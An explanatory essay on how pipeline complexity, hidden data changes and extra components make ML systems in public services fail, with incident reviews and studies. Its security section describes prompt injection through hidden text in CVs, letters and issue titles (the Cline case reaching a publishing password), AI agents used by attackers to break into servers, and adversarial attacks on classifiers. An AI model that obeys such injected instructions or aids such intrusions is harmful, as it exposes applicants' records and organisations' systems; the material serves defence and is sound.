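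The failure is hard to notice. The field keeps its name and format, the amounts are plausible, the program runs without an error message, and staff still receive 500 claims a month. They may find 60 overpayments instead of 125, but they learn this only as they finish the checks, and they may conclude that claimants have become more honest. Nobody checks Brian's claim, so nobody learns that the score missed him. A change in the claimants themselves, a form of distribution shift, could do similar damage without any department redefining anything.

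The failure came from pipeline complexity, in this case a single feed from another department. The model is about as simple as a model can be, and a written rule to check everyone with a gap above £200 would have failed in the same way. Model complexity matters more when someone tries to find the fault. A clerk can recalculate Anna's score by hand and notice a £400 gap that should not be there. A hospital running eCARTv5, a boosted-tree score with 97 inputs, has many more fields that could change, and no nurse could trace the effect of one of them on paper.

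### How a repair can spread the damage

Suppose that in June an analyst notices the falling number of overpayments and retrains the model on recent claims. The gap now mostly measures how much tax people pay, so retraining lowers its weight. Overpayments are also more common among people who change jobs often, so the weight on job changes rises to compensate. The new formula might be s = −3.2 + 0.1g + 0.9c. A claimant with three job changes and no gap moves from 14% to 38%, although neither the claimant's circumstances nor the job records have changed.

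Sculley and colleagues use the term "entanglement" for the way a change to one part of a model can affect the rest, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". This applies to a model's inputs, settings and choice of training data. They suggest tracking changes in predictions for separate groups of cases, since an overall average can hide large shifts, and splitting a task between separate models where it divides naturally. However, when a system combines models that compensate for one another's errors, improving one can make the combination less accurate.

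An analyst in a hurry might leave the model alone and train a small second model to correct its output. For claimants who pay tax, the second model would learn to subtract about 2 from s, which is what a false gap of £400 adds, and Anna's score would return to 10%. Then in the autumn the tax department brings back the take-home figure. The original model now receives correct data, but the second model still subtracts 2. A taxpayer who hides £500 a month and has not changed jobs should score 38% but scores 8%, so improving the data has made the system worse. Sculley and colleagues call such a chain of models a correction cascade, and warn that it can reach a deadlock in which improving any one part harms the whole. They recommend training the original model to tell the cases apart, or building a separate model.

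Other teams may also be using the score without telling anyone. Suppose the housing team found the benefits scores in a shared folder and began refusing hardship loans to anyone above 30%. Anna loses her loan in April because of a change to a tax record, and the benefits office doesn't know that the housing team uses its scores. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. The model's owners can't see which decisions depend on it, so they can no longer improve it safely. Access controls would prevent this, but without them a team working to a deadline will use whatever data is easiest to get.

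The score can also affect the data used to train the next model. The office knows whether a claim was correct only if someone checked it, and from April staff checked few low earners like Brian. Next year's training data will contain few overpayments to low earners, so the new model will probably rank them even lower. This is a direct feedback loop. A hidden feedback loop involves events outside the software. If the housing team's decision leads Anna to lose her loan, and she changes jobs to cover the rent, her c rises and so does her benefits score. Loops that develop over months are especially hard to notice because no single update looks wrong.

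### Glue code and configuration

The formula is a tiny part of the benefits office's software. The office also needs programs that match claimants across two databases, convert weekly pay to monthly pay, fill in missing values and feed the result to a general-purpose statistics package. Engineers call this glue code. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system may be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code. Glue code also makes it harder for the office to switch packages, because the code around the package would have to be rewritten. As staff add data sources, the data-preparation steps can grow into what Sculley and colleagues call a pipeline jungle, which engineers can test only by running it from end to end.

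Parts that a system no longer needs tend to stay in place, where they can cause failures later. Sculley and colleagues describe a shop that switches to new product numbers but keeps the old ones as an extra input to its model. A year later someone stops filling in the old numbers, and predictions for older products fail. Removing each input in turn and measuring the loss of accuracy would have shown that the model could do without the old numbers. Abandoned experiments left in live code can also cause failures. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes in 2012, apparently because its system ran obsolete code of this kind.

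Configuration means the settings that tell the system which data, inputs and options to use. The benefits office would need a setting to use the old definition of pay for claims before April and the new one afterwards, and perhaps another to skip a week when the feed failed. In a mature system, these settings can take up far more lines than the code. A typo in any of them can change the scores, but according to Sculley and colleagues, engineers often treat settings as an afterthought and may not test them.

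### Silent and loud failures in practice

An error in transferring patient data may have given British doctors wrong heart-risk scores between 2009 and 2016. The scores came from QRISK2, a regression formula that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, which doctors use in deciding whom to treat. In April 2016, TPP found that its patient-record software, SystmOne, had matched medical codes wrongly when it filled in the calculator from patients' records, according to a notice on the website of the doctors' magazine Pulse. Doctors who cleared the calculator and typed in the details themselves got correct scores, as did users of the online version, so the formula itself was sound.

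Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that wrong QRisk2 scores in TPP's software affected up to 270,000 patients. The MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, said some scores had been too high and others too low, and judged the overall risk to the affected patients to be low. The case shows that a simple, published formula can give wrong results unnoticed for years once software fills it in automatically.

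On 18 November 2025, a single fault at the internet company Cloudflare caused both an obvious failure and a silent one (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query then began returning duplicate rows. This doubled the size of the input file for a machine-learning model that estimates whether a web request comes from a bot. The model used about 60 inputs. Cloudflare's newer traffic software had a limit of 200 and crashed when the file exceeded it, so visitors to its customers' websites saw error pages. An automated test detected the problem within three minutes of the first errors, and engineers restored most traffic about three hours later by putting back an earlier file.

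Cloudflare's older traffic software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. In a benefits office, a crash would probably do less harm than wrong scores, because staff would know at once that they had no scores.

Language models can also get worse without producing an error message. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how bugs degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. One bug sent 0.8% of the requests for one model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Users began complaining in early August, but the company opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests had not caught the problem, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake.

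Another of the bugs developed much like a correction cascade. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a fault in the step that chooses the next word. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the cause, which exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. The deeper fault appeared and disappeared with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

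Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, had a similar failure in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, none of them to the model. Willison (2026), a programmer who comments on AI, highlights one that was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once when a user returned after an idle hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning at every step for the rest of the session, so the agent repeated itself and lost track of earlier work. Anthropic's tests missed all three faults. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different versions from customers, the clearing bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow to reveal a 3% drop in quality. A public body that bought such an agent would have had no obvious way to find the cause, and a claimant harmed by it might not have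 known that an agent was involved.

### Counting the shortcuts that developers admit

These cases show that the mechanisms are real, but not how common they are. Researchers have tried to measure this by counting self-admitted technical debt, meaning comments in which programmers say their own code needs more work, such as "TODO: fix this properly". The largest comparison, *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023), used a program to detect such comments in 318 open-source machine-learning projects and 318 other projects. The program flagged 1.87% of comments in the machine-learning code and 0.93% in the rest. Debt was more common in the steps that prepare data and build models than in those that validate and deploy them, which fits the warnings about data dependencies.

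The doubling may have causes other than machine learning. The machine-learning projects were younger, had fewer contributors and changed more lines at a time. Hurried work by small teams could leave more shortcuts in any kind of software.

In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) repeated the study on 477 projects. They compared 159 built around language models, 159 of Bhatia and colleagues' older machine-learning projects and 159 that used no machine learning.

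| | Language-model projects | Older machine-learning projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged as debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median days before a project's first debt | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
| Flagged comments later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| First flagged comment in a file later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

By this count, machine-learning code has 1.27 times as much admitted debt as other code, compared with twice as much in the earlier study. The researchers suggest that better tools and shared practices have narrowed the gap. But the percentages rose steeply between the two studies, from 1.87% to 4.10% for machine learning and from 0.93% to 3.23% for other software. They evidently depend heavily on which projects researchers pick and when they look, so a small difference between groups is weak evidence.

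The language-model projects went more than twice as long as the older machine-learning projects before their first admitted debt. Their developers may have started more carefully. The difference may also reflect age, since the language-model projects date from after November 2022 and the others from 2015 to 2021. The timing figures need some caution, because the paper reports a median wait of 1,144 days before a language-model file's first debt. That is longer than the roughly three years between the start of the period the paper covers and the end of data collection in early November 2025.

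Developers removed about half of all comments flagging debt, but fewer than one in twenty of those that came first in their file. Selvanayagam and colleagues conclude that early compromises become part of a program's structure, and they advise teams to review new files more strictly. The pattern is as strong in ordinary software, so it is a reason to take care with the first version of any system, not an argument against machine learning in particular.

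All these figures depend on the detection program, which makes many mistakes. When Selvanayagam and colleagues read 377 of the flagged comments from language-model projects, 166 of them, or 44%, admitted no debt. Of the 611 flagged comments that Bhatia and colleagues sampled, 40% were false positives or too vague to classify. Selvanayagam and colleagues did not measure the error rate separately for the other two groups. If 44% of the flags were wrong in machine-learning code and 30% in other code, the true rates would be about 2.3% in both, and the gap would disappear. False positives could also make the first debt in a file look more permanent than it is, since nobody has a reason to delete a harmless comment.

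The method also misses debt that nobody wrote down. The redefined pay field in the benefits example would leave no comment in the code, because nobody at the office knew about it. For the same reason, the method mostly misses undeclared consumers, feedback loops and unclear agreements with suppliers. Both studies cover only open-source Python code, so they offer little direct evidence about the closed systems that vendors sell to hospitals and councils.

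### Debt from suppliers

The types of debt in language-model software show its particular problems better than the totals do. Selvanayagam and colleagues classified 143 genuine comments and found three kinds that earlier studies had not described. In 11.2% of the comments, developers were waiting for someone else to update a library. In 6.3% they had worked around a missing or faulty feature in a model's supporting software, and in 4.9% they had put off specialised work to make the code run faster. Among comments that the researchers could tie to a stage of development, deployment and monitoring was the most common stage, at 30%. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) studied code from January 2024 that called commercial language models. The largest source of debt specific to such models was prompts, the written instructions that developers give them, which accounted for 6.6% of 998 sampled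 comments. Model settings, supporting frameworks and cost followed.

A public body that pays for access to a language model depends on its supplier, which may change the model without notice. Murphy and Underwood point out in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* that a system called GPT-4o at 4.18 pm need not be the same system at 6.16 pm, because the provider may have retrained it, rewritten its hidden instructions or added filters. Customers usually can't tell which of these has happened. In the benefits example, this is as if the tax department could redefine every field at once, with no record of the old definitions.

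### What breaks in a large pipeline

Google's records of its own outages are a more direct measure than code comments. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) sorted the failures of one of the company's oldest and largest machine-learning pipelines by cause. Most had little to do with machine learning and more to do with the pipeline being a distributed system, one that runs on many computers that have to work together. In the slides *Demystifying ML in Production*, their colleague McGlohon puts the share of failures inherent to machine learning at 30% and the share inherent to distributed systems at 40%. Typical causes were poorly tested updates, overloaded machines and unexpected interactions between systems.

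These figures suggest that outages come more from pipeline complexity than from the model, so an agency could reduce them more by cutting feeds and services than by replacing a boosted-tree model with a points score inside the same pipeline. However, a complex model often comes with a longer pipeline, so the two causes are hard to separate in a real purchase. A system without machine learning would also avoid the 30% altogether, which is a sizeable share.

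The evidence comes from one pipeline at a company whose systems are far larger than a council's. A model on a single hospital server would have fewer coordination faults. The review also covers outages, which are failures that someone noticed. An input whose meaning changes, as the pay field's did, may never be recorded as an outage, so the true share of faults tied to data and models could be higher. In a later talk, Underwood (2021) agrees that machine-learning outages often look like those of other distributed systems, and adds that a model's output quality is hard to monitor.

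### How little the research says about harm

Two reviews from 2026 organise this literature but add few measurements. Tukur and colleagues reviewed 60 studies, listed 31 types of debt and linked them to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. They based these links on what the studies report and argue, and did not observe how often a given type of debt led to an accident. Their follow-up, *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), reinterprets the same 31 types for AI agents. For example, an agent that stores notes between tasks may carry an outdated fact into later decisions, and one agent's mistake may spread to others that use its output. These are plausible extensions of the mechanisms that Sculley and colleagues described, but the paper derives them from theory and leaves measurement to future research.

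Hardly any of this research measures harm to people. Bhatia et al. and Selvanayagam et al. counted comments, Papasian and Underwood counted outages, and Sculley et al. described their experience without counting anything. Among the incidents above, officials assessed the risk to patients only for QRISK2, and they judged it low overall. So there is good evidence that complex pipelines fail and that some failures go unnoticed for a long time, but very little on how many people lose money, health or liberty as a result. An agency can't yet compare a figure for this harm with a vendor's accuracy gain, but the lack of a figure is not evidence that the harm is zero.

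### Can good practice keep the debt manageable?

Engineers reply that teams can manage this kind of debt with ordinary discipline. McGlohon argues that machine-learning systems are no stranger than other large systems. She recommends that teams make failures obvious, test every change to code, settings and data before it goes live, agree with the owners of each data source on what the system needs, and plan for backlogs. To protect the data, she advises making it easy to return to an earlier version and using simpler models with fewer dependencies. Sculley and colleagues also suggest keeping frozen copies of unstable inputs, which protect a model from sudden changes but go out of date.

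The benefits office could apply most of this with little extra work. If it had compared the average pay gap each month with the previous month's, it would have seen a jump in April, before staff opened a single claim. It could arrange for the tax department to give notice of any redefinition. It could also choose 50 of its 500 monthly checks at random, which Sculley and colleagues suggest to weaken feedback loops. If 4% of all claims contain an overpayment, these checks would find about two a month, while the 50 lowest-ranked claims they replace would have yielded seven or eight. In return, the office would get an unbiased estimate of what its score misses, and would sometimes check people like Brian.

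Some evidence supports the engineers' reply. Most of Google's outages had familiar causes with long-established remedies. Developers of older machine-learning projects removed 53.9% of their flagged comments, almost the same share as in other software. Cloudflare ended its crash by restoring an earlier file. But none of these sources compares similar systems with and without the recommended practices, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

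The reply is weakest on silent failures. Murphy and Underwood argue that the usual methods work poorly on learned systems, which may give different answers to the same question, so engineers cannot check their health against a fixed answer. Engineers often release a new version to a few users first, but a model may need weeks of use before its quality is clear. Repairs are also slower because building a new large model can take months and cost millions of dollars. Murphy and Underwood also cite a 2024 survey in which half of practitioners did not monitor how their models performed in use.

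Even a well-resourced company like Anthropic has struggled to catch faults before its users do. After the 2025 faults, it promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live service. In 2026 three more faults got past its tests, and user complaints again led it to investigate. It has since promised to have more staff use the public version, run broader tests and release changes gradually. Its customers could at least see bad answers and complain. Claimants usually don't see their risk scores, so a benefits office can't count on them to report faults and has to pay for its own checks on every data feed it adds.

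## Does complexity give attackers more ways in?

The redefined pay field and the wrong heart-risk scores were accidents, but attackers cause failures on purpose, to get money, steal records or shut a service down. Every part of a system they can reach gives them another place to attack, and together these places make up the system's attack surface.

Suppose a council could run its emergency grants service in three ways. In the simplest, applicants fill in a web form and the software applies a written rule, such as paying anyone who has less than £500 in savings and an eviction notice. The second adds a classifier, a model trained on past cases to estimate how likely each application is to be fraudulent. In the third, an AI agent reads applicants' letters, searches the council's files, sends emails and orders payments.

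| Entry point | Form | Classifier | Agent | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website and database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Steal or alter records, take over the server |
| Applicants' answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Get a false claim through |
| Software packages | Few | More | Most | Steal the passwords stored on the machine |
| Training data | No | Yes | Yes | Teach the model to miss certain cases |
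| Model file | No | Yes | Yes | Change decisions, or run hidden code when staff load the file |
| Software that runs the model | No | Yes | Yes | Take over the server |
| Instructions in text the model reads | No | No | Yes | Make the system act for the attacker |
| Tools the model can call | No | No | Yes | Do whatever the tools allow |

If the council rents its language model, the supplier holds the training data and model file, and the council has to trust the supplier to protect them.

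The two extra rows understate how much the agent differs from the classifier. The classifier can only return a score, so clever wording in a letter can at most improve that application's score, whereas an agent that reads the same letter can act on it.

### Instructions hidden in a letter

In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into text that a language model is meant only to read, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so. He also explains why engineers may never be able to fully prevent these attacks.

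He compares it with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on websites. Programs use SQL to give commands to databases. On a badly written site, an attacker can type a command into a box meant for a name, and the database carries it out. Engineers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's words separately, so that the database can never treat the words as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's letter as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which part is the letter, or train the model to give their own instructions priority, but these measures only make an attack harder, not impossible. He concludes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

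A harmless test shows how easily staff could miss such text. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, a five-question algebra quiz. One version of the file also contained a sixth question that was invisible on the page, and both assistants solved it. In the grants office, a clerk who checked the agent's work against the printed letter would not see everything the agent had read. Criminals already use this method. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI email assistants.

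Cline, which makes an AI programming tool, lost control of one of its releases after giving an AI assistant too much power. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company set up the assistant in December 2025 to sort users' public problem reports. Anyone could post a report, and the assistant could run commands on its computer, so an attacker could give it instructions through a report's title. That computer was not fully separated from the process that publishes new versions of Cline's software, so an attacker could reach the publishing password.

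Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the hole on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. The company removed the assistant within 30 minutes and tried to cancel the password, but deleted the wrong one. Eight days later someone used the password, which still worked, to publish a version of Cline that also installed an unrelated program on users' computers. Users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so it was available, according to the blog post summarised in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

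The extra program was legitimate software, so the harm was small, but whoever held the password could have published something worse. Cline concluded that giving the assistant these powers was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. A form that asked users to pick a category for their report would have sorted the reports without running any commands. Cline could also have kept the assistant but removed its ability to run commands, and it now plans to limit any future automation to read-only access. The delay in January was a management failure that could have happened with any software.

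### Compromised packages and exposed servers

Programmers rarely write a whole system themselves. They download packages of ready-made code, many from a public library called the Python Package Index (PyPI), and each package can install others. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched for data such as database passwords and the keys to cloud computing accounts. Some victims had LiteLLM only because other software they installed, such as a toolkit for building agents, had installed it automatically.

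PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before its staff blocked the package. LiteLLM says the exposure lasted about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure seems more likely, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, well above the usual rate of about 1,700 for all versions. The number of affected organisations is unknown, since automated systems often download the same package many times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took whichever version was newest. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were not affected, because it fixes the exact version of each package.

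In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the theft to a security scanner called Trivy. The company ran Trivy automatically, without locking it to a specific version, in the same environment that held the publishing passwords. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, so running it gave them the passwords. This supports Perrow's warning that safeguards are extra parts that can cause new accidents.

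A grant form has no reason to install LiteLLM, so the simplest version of the service would have avoided this attack. It could still have been exposed to other parts of the campaign, because the same compromise of Trivy led to poisoned versions of telnyx, a package for phone calls and text messages that a council might well use to send appointment reminders. Pinning packages to specific versions protects both simple and complex systems. PyPI also advises developers to wait a few days before installing a new release, except for urgent security fixes, so that others have time to find malicious code.

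Attackers also look for software that answers requests from the internet. Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*, describes an attack that Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, made public in November 2026. An attacker, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, directed AI agents to take control of servers at several East Asian universities. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database and tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords on another server, both without success. A third server ran MONAI Label, an AI-assisted tool for labeling medical images. There the agents found a flaw that nobody had reported, and in about 11 minutes they were writing files to the server. They then took it over completely.

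The flaw was in a file-upload feature, which many websites have, and had nothing to do with machine learning. MONAI Label added risk because it was one more program on the network. Hospitals and universities use such tools mainly to prepare images for training models, so an institution with no image model to train could have done without it. One that needed it could have kept it off the public internet. Software for building agents carries the same risk. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026), attackers were taking over standard installations of Langflow, a tool for building agents, without logging in.

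These cases show that attackers can get in through AI components, but not how much more often they succeed against services that use AI. Measuring that would require comparing break-ins per service with and without AI.

### Do larger models resist manipulation better?

A more complex model might make up for some of its extra entry points if it were much harder to fool. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two families of language models, the largest about 1,500 times the size of the smallest. The researchers trained the models on yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam or telling whether a film review is positive. They then used an automated search to add a short string of text to each example to try to make the model answer wrongly. They measured the attack success rate, the share of examples that a model classified correctly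 before the attack and wrongly after it.

Increasing size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no difference.

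Results for larger models improve after adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, add the attacked examples with the right answers to its training data, and repeat. Larger models learned more from each attacked example and were often better at resisting kinds of attack they had not trained on. But they needed more computing to process each example, so small models gained more from the same amount of computing. At every size, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computing made attacks succeed more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think very large, heavily trained models might eventually reverse it. Their largest models had no more than 14 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, so the reversal is an extrapolation.

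Larger models take more computing to attack, which is a slight point in their favour. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computing it takes to make a model break its safety rules. A heavy automated search needed 20 times as much against the larger models as against the smaller ones, while a lighter method that rewords the request needed 2.8 times as much. Yet the attacks succeeded about as often at every size. An amateur attacking a public chatbot will probably use the rewording method, which takes very little computing even against the larger models.

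Model size is therefore a poor reason for the grants office to feel safe. Size also added little accuracy on the simplest of these tasks. Without an attack, the smallest model in the study by Howe and colleagues recognised spam with at least 98% accuracy, compared with 99% for a model more than a thousand times larger.

### Simple systems under attack

A written rule is easy to cheat once people know it. If the benefits office checked every claimant whose declared pay was more than £200 a month below the tax record, a dishonest claimant could leave out £190 every month without ever being checked. The office's regression is almost as easy to cheat. In a normal month, staff check claims that score about 15% or more. A claimant who knows the formula, s = −3 + 0.5g + 0.4c, and has not changed jobs can hide £240 a month and score 14%. A boosted-tree model with a hundred inputs would be harder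 to reverse-engineer, but part of that protection comes from keeping the model secret. Honest claimants also have an interest in knowing how the office chooses whom to check.

Hiding text from human readers is also older than language models. Walsh (2026) recalls in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that website owners used white text on a white background 25 years ago to climb search rankings. This can work because a program that only counts words includes the invisible ones.

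Lists of banned words have a similar weakness. David C advises against using a list of forbidden phrases to stop prompt injection, because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways. Keyword lists for spam or fraud have the same problem. A learned filter can recognise a message that avoids every listed word but otherwise resembles past spam, which is a security benefit of model complexity. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because Howe and colleagues did not compare their models with a keyword list. Their attacks also show that a determined opponent can get past a learned filter. This matters little for a spam filter, because a failure lets through an unwanted message but gives the sender no control over anything.

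Attackers also target ordinary websites. *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents appear to have tried SQL injection against the sites of the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada while looking for public data. Engineers know how to prevent SQL injection completely, so a well-built form is safe from it, but it can still be exposed to new flaws in the software it runs on. On 17 October 2026, Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Moses notes that this was four days before the flaws became public. All three versions of the grants service might run on PHP, and if so, an attacker could use such flaws against any of them.

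The search for weak points is also getting faster. The US agency CISA has responded to numerous attacks on federal, state and local bodies in which the attackers used AI agents (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). One of the tools was Cairn, which the attackers of the university servers also used. When a search takes minutes of machine time instead of days of skilled work, a council can no longer assume that nobody will bother with a forgotten test server.

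### Entry points and the damage behind them

Counting entry points is a poor measure of risk, because some lead almost nowhere. The expected harm from attacks in a year is roughly

p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …,

where p is the chance that an attacker gets in at a particular point and d is the damage they can do from there. A new package or server adds one term to the sum. A new tool for an agent is worse, because it raises d for every piece of text the agent reads.

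Suppose the grants agent reads 20,000 letters a year, one in 5,000 contains hidden instructions, and the model follows a quarter of them. That makes one successful attack a year. If the agent can only summarise letters for a clerk, the attacker gets a misleading summary of their own application, and the council may lose one grant. If the agent can search every file and send emails, the same letter could make it send out every applicant's records, even though the entry points and the model are the same.

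A stored credential can do great damage even when nobody manipulates a model, as a breach in August 2025 showed. The internet company Cloudflare (2025) had put a chatbot called Drift on its website for visitors to contact it. Salesloft, the chatbot's supplier, held a credential that opened Cloudflare's customer support records. Intruders broke into Salesloft, took the credential and copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found 104 access keys to its own services in the stolen text, replaced them and saw no sign that anyone had used them. Hundreds of other organisations lost data through the same supplier. A contact form that emailed each message to staff would not have needed access to the records, and a chatbot that could create new cases but not read old ones would have been nearly as safe.

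Pipeline complexity therefore matters more for security than model complexity. The most dangerous kind is a connection that gives a program broad power over records, money or other software, especially when the program also reads text from strangers, as Cline's assistant did. Packages that update themselves and servers open to the internet are the next most dangerous, but they have well-known remedies. The number of parameters matters least. Choosing a language model over a classifier does matter a great deal once the system has tools, because only the language model can treat text it was given to process as instructions.

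David C endorses the rule that, in such systems, a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person has. Under this rule, an agent that opens an applicant's letter could look up only that applicant's file and could not order a payment. A clerk would have to approve each grant, so the council would lose much of what it wanted from the agent and would have to compare this limited agent with a web form that asks the same questions.

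## When do extra components, agents or safeguards make a system less reliable?

A clerk who must approve each payment before the grants agent can make it is an extra component added for safety. Some extra components make a service safer, while others only add a new way for it to fail, and simple arithmetic explains much of the difference.

### Chains of steps

Suppose the grants agent handles an application in ten steps, such as reading the letter, finding the file and checking the savings figure, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If one mistake spoils the result and mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole process succeeds is the product of the chances for each step:

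R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a ten-step process succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and a twenty-step process about 82%. The office would get nearly one application in ten wrong with ten steps, and almost one in five with twenty. To make a twenty-step process 99% reliable, each step would have to succeed 99.95% of the time, which allows one mistake in 2,000.

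Real agents can do better than this because they sometimes notice a mistake and try again, but they can also do worse because an early mistake makes later ones more likely. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on the failures of AI agents and concluded that failure grows faster than task length. It cites a 2025 experiment in which web-browsing agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but under 10% of the same tasks after a long history of earlier actions. The agents lost sight of the goal and repeated themselves. The paper also cites an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete with 50% success has doubled about every seven months since 2019, so newer agents should get further before they fail in this way.

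### Two checks with the same blind spot

Backups reduce the chance of failure because the individual chances of failure multiply. If two fraud checks each miss 10% of false claims, and their misses are independent, only 1% of false claims will get past both. But if both checks take a claimant's income from the same tax record, an error in that record will affect both.

Engineers estimate the effect with the beta-factor model, which they first used for nuclear plants. Let q be the chance that one check misses a false claim, and let β be the share of those misses that have a cause common to both checks. The common cause strikes with probability βq and defeats both checks at once. Otherwise each check fails for its own reasons, with probability (1 − β)q. So

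P(both miss) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With q = 0.1 and β = 0.3, the combined miss rate is 0.03 + 0.07², or about 3.5%, three and a half times the rate for independent checks. A third check of the same kind would lower it only to 3.03%, and adding more could never bring it below 3%. The office would do better to make the two checks less alike, for example by having one use payslips. If that cut β to 0.1, the combined miss rate would fall to about 1.8%.

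### Language models that make the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. An agency that buys the two best models from different companies may therefore find that their errors overlap more than it expected.

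The same researchers simulated 20 employers that each used a language model, picked at random, to choose a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen independently. People who apply to several councils for housing could face the same problem if the councils all use language models to sort applications.

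Shared mistakes also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting cannot identify which model is right.

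The effective number of independent voters in a group of n is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the voters' errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies count as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time and one alone 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Different models also make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors, so three such models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters by the same formula, or 1.3 by the paper's own estimate.

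A majority vote can reduce failures even when its members share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, and found that the versions often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The study ran 48 versions, each of which had passed an initial test, on a million random cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, against 115 expected by chance, and many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Yet a majority vote of three versions failed on 131 cases, while a single version failed on 387 on average.

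That is a reduction of two-thirds, but far less than independent failures would have given. If three versions each failed independently 387 times in a million, a majority would fail together only about once in two million cases. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to recover some of the difference. Across 38 models, groups whose members were chosen for producing text in different ways gave more correct answers by majority vote than equally capable groups chosen without considering how they produced text.

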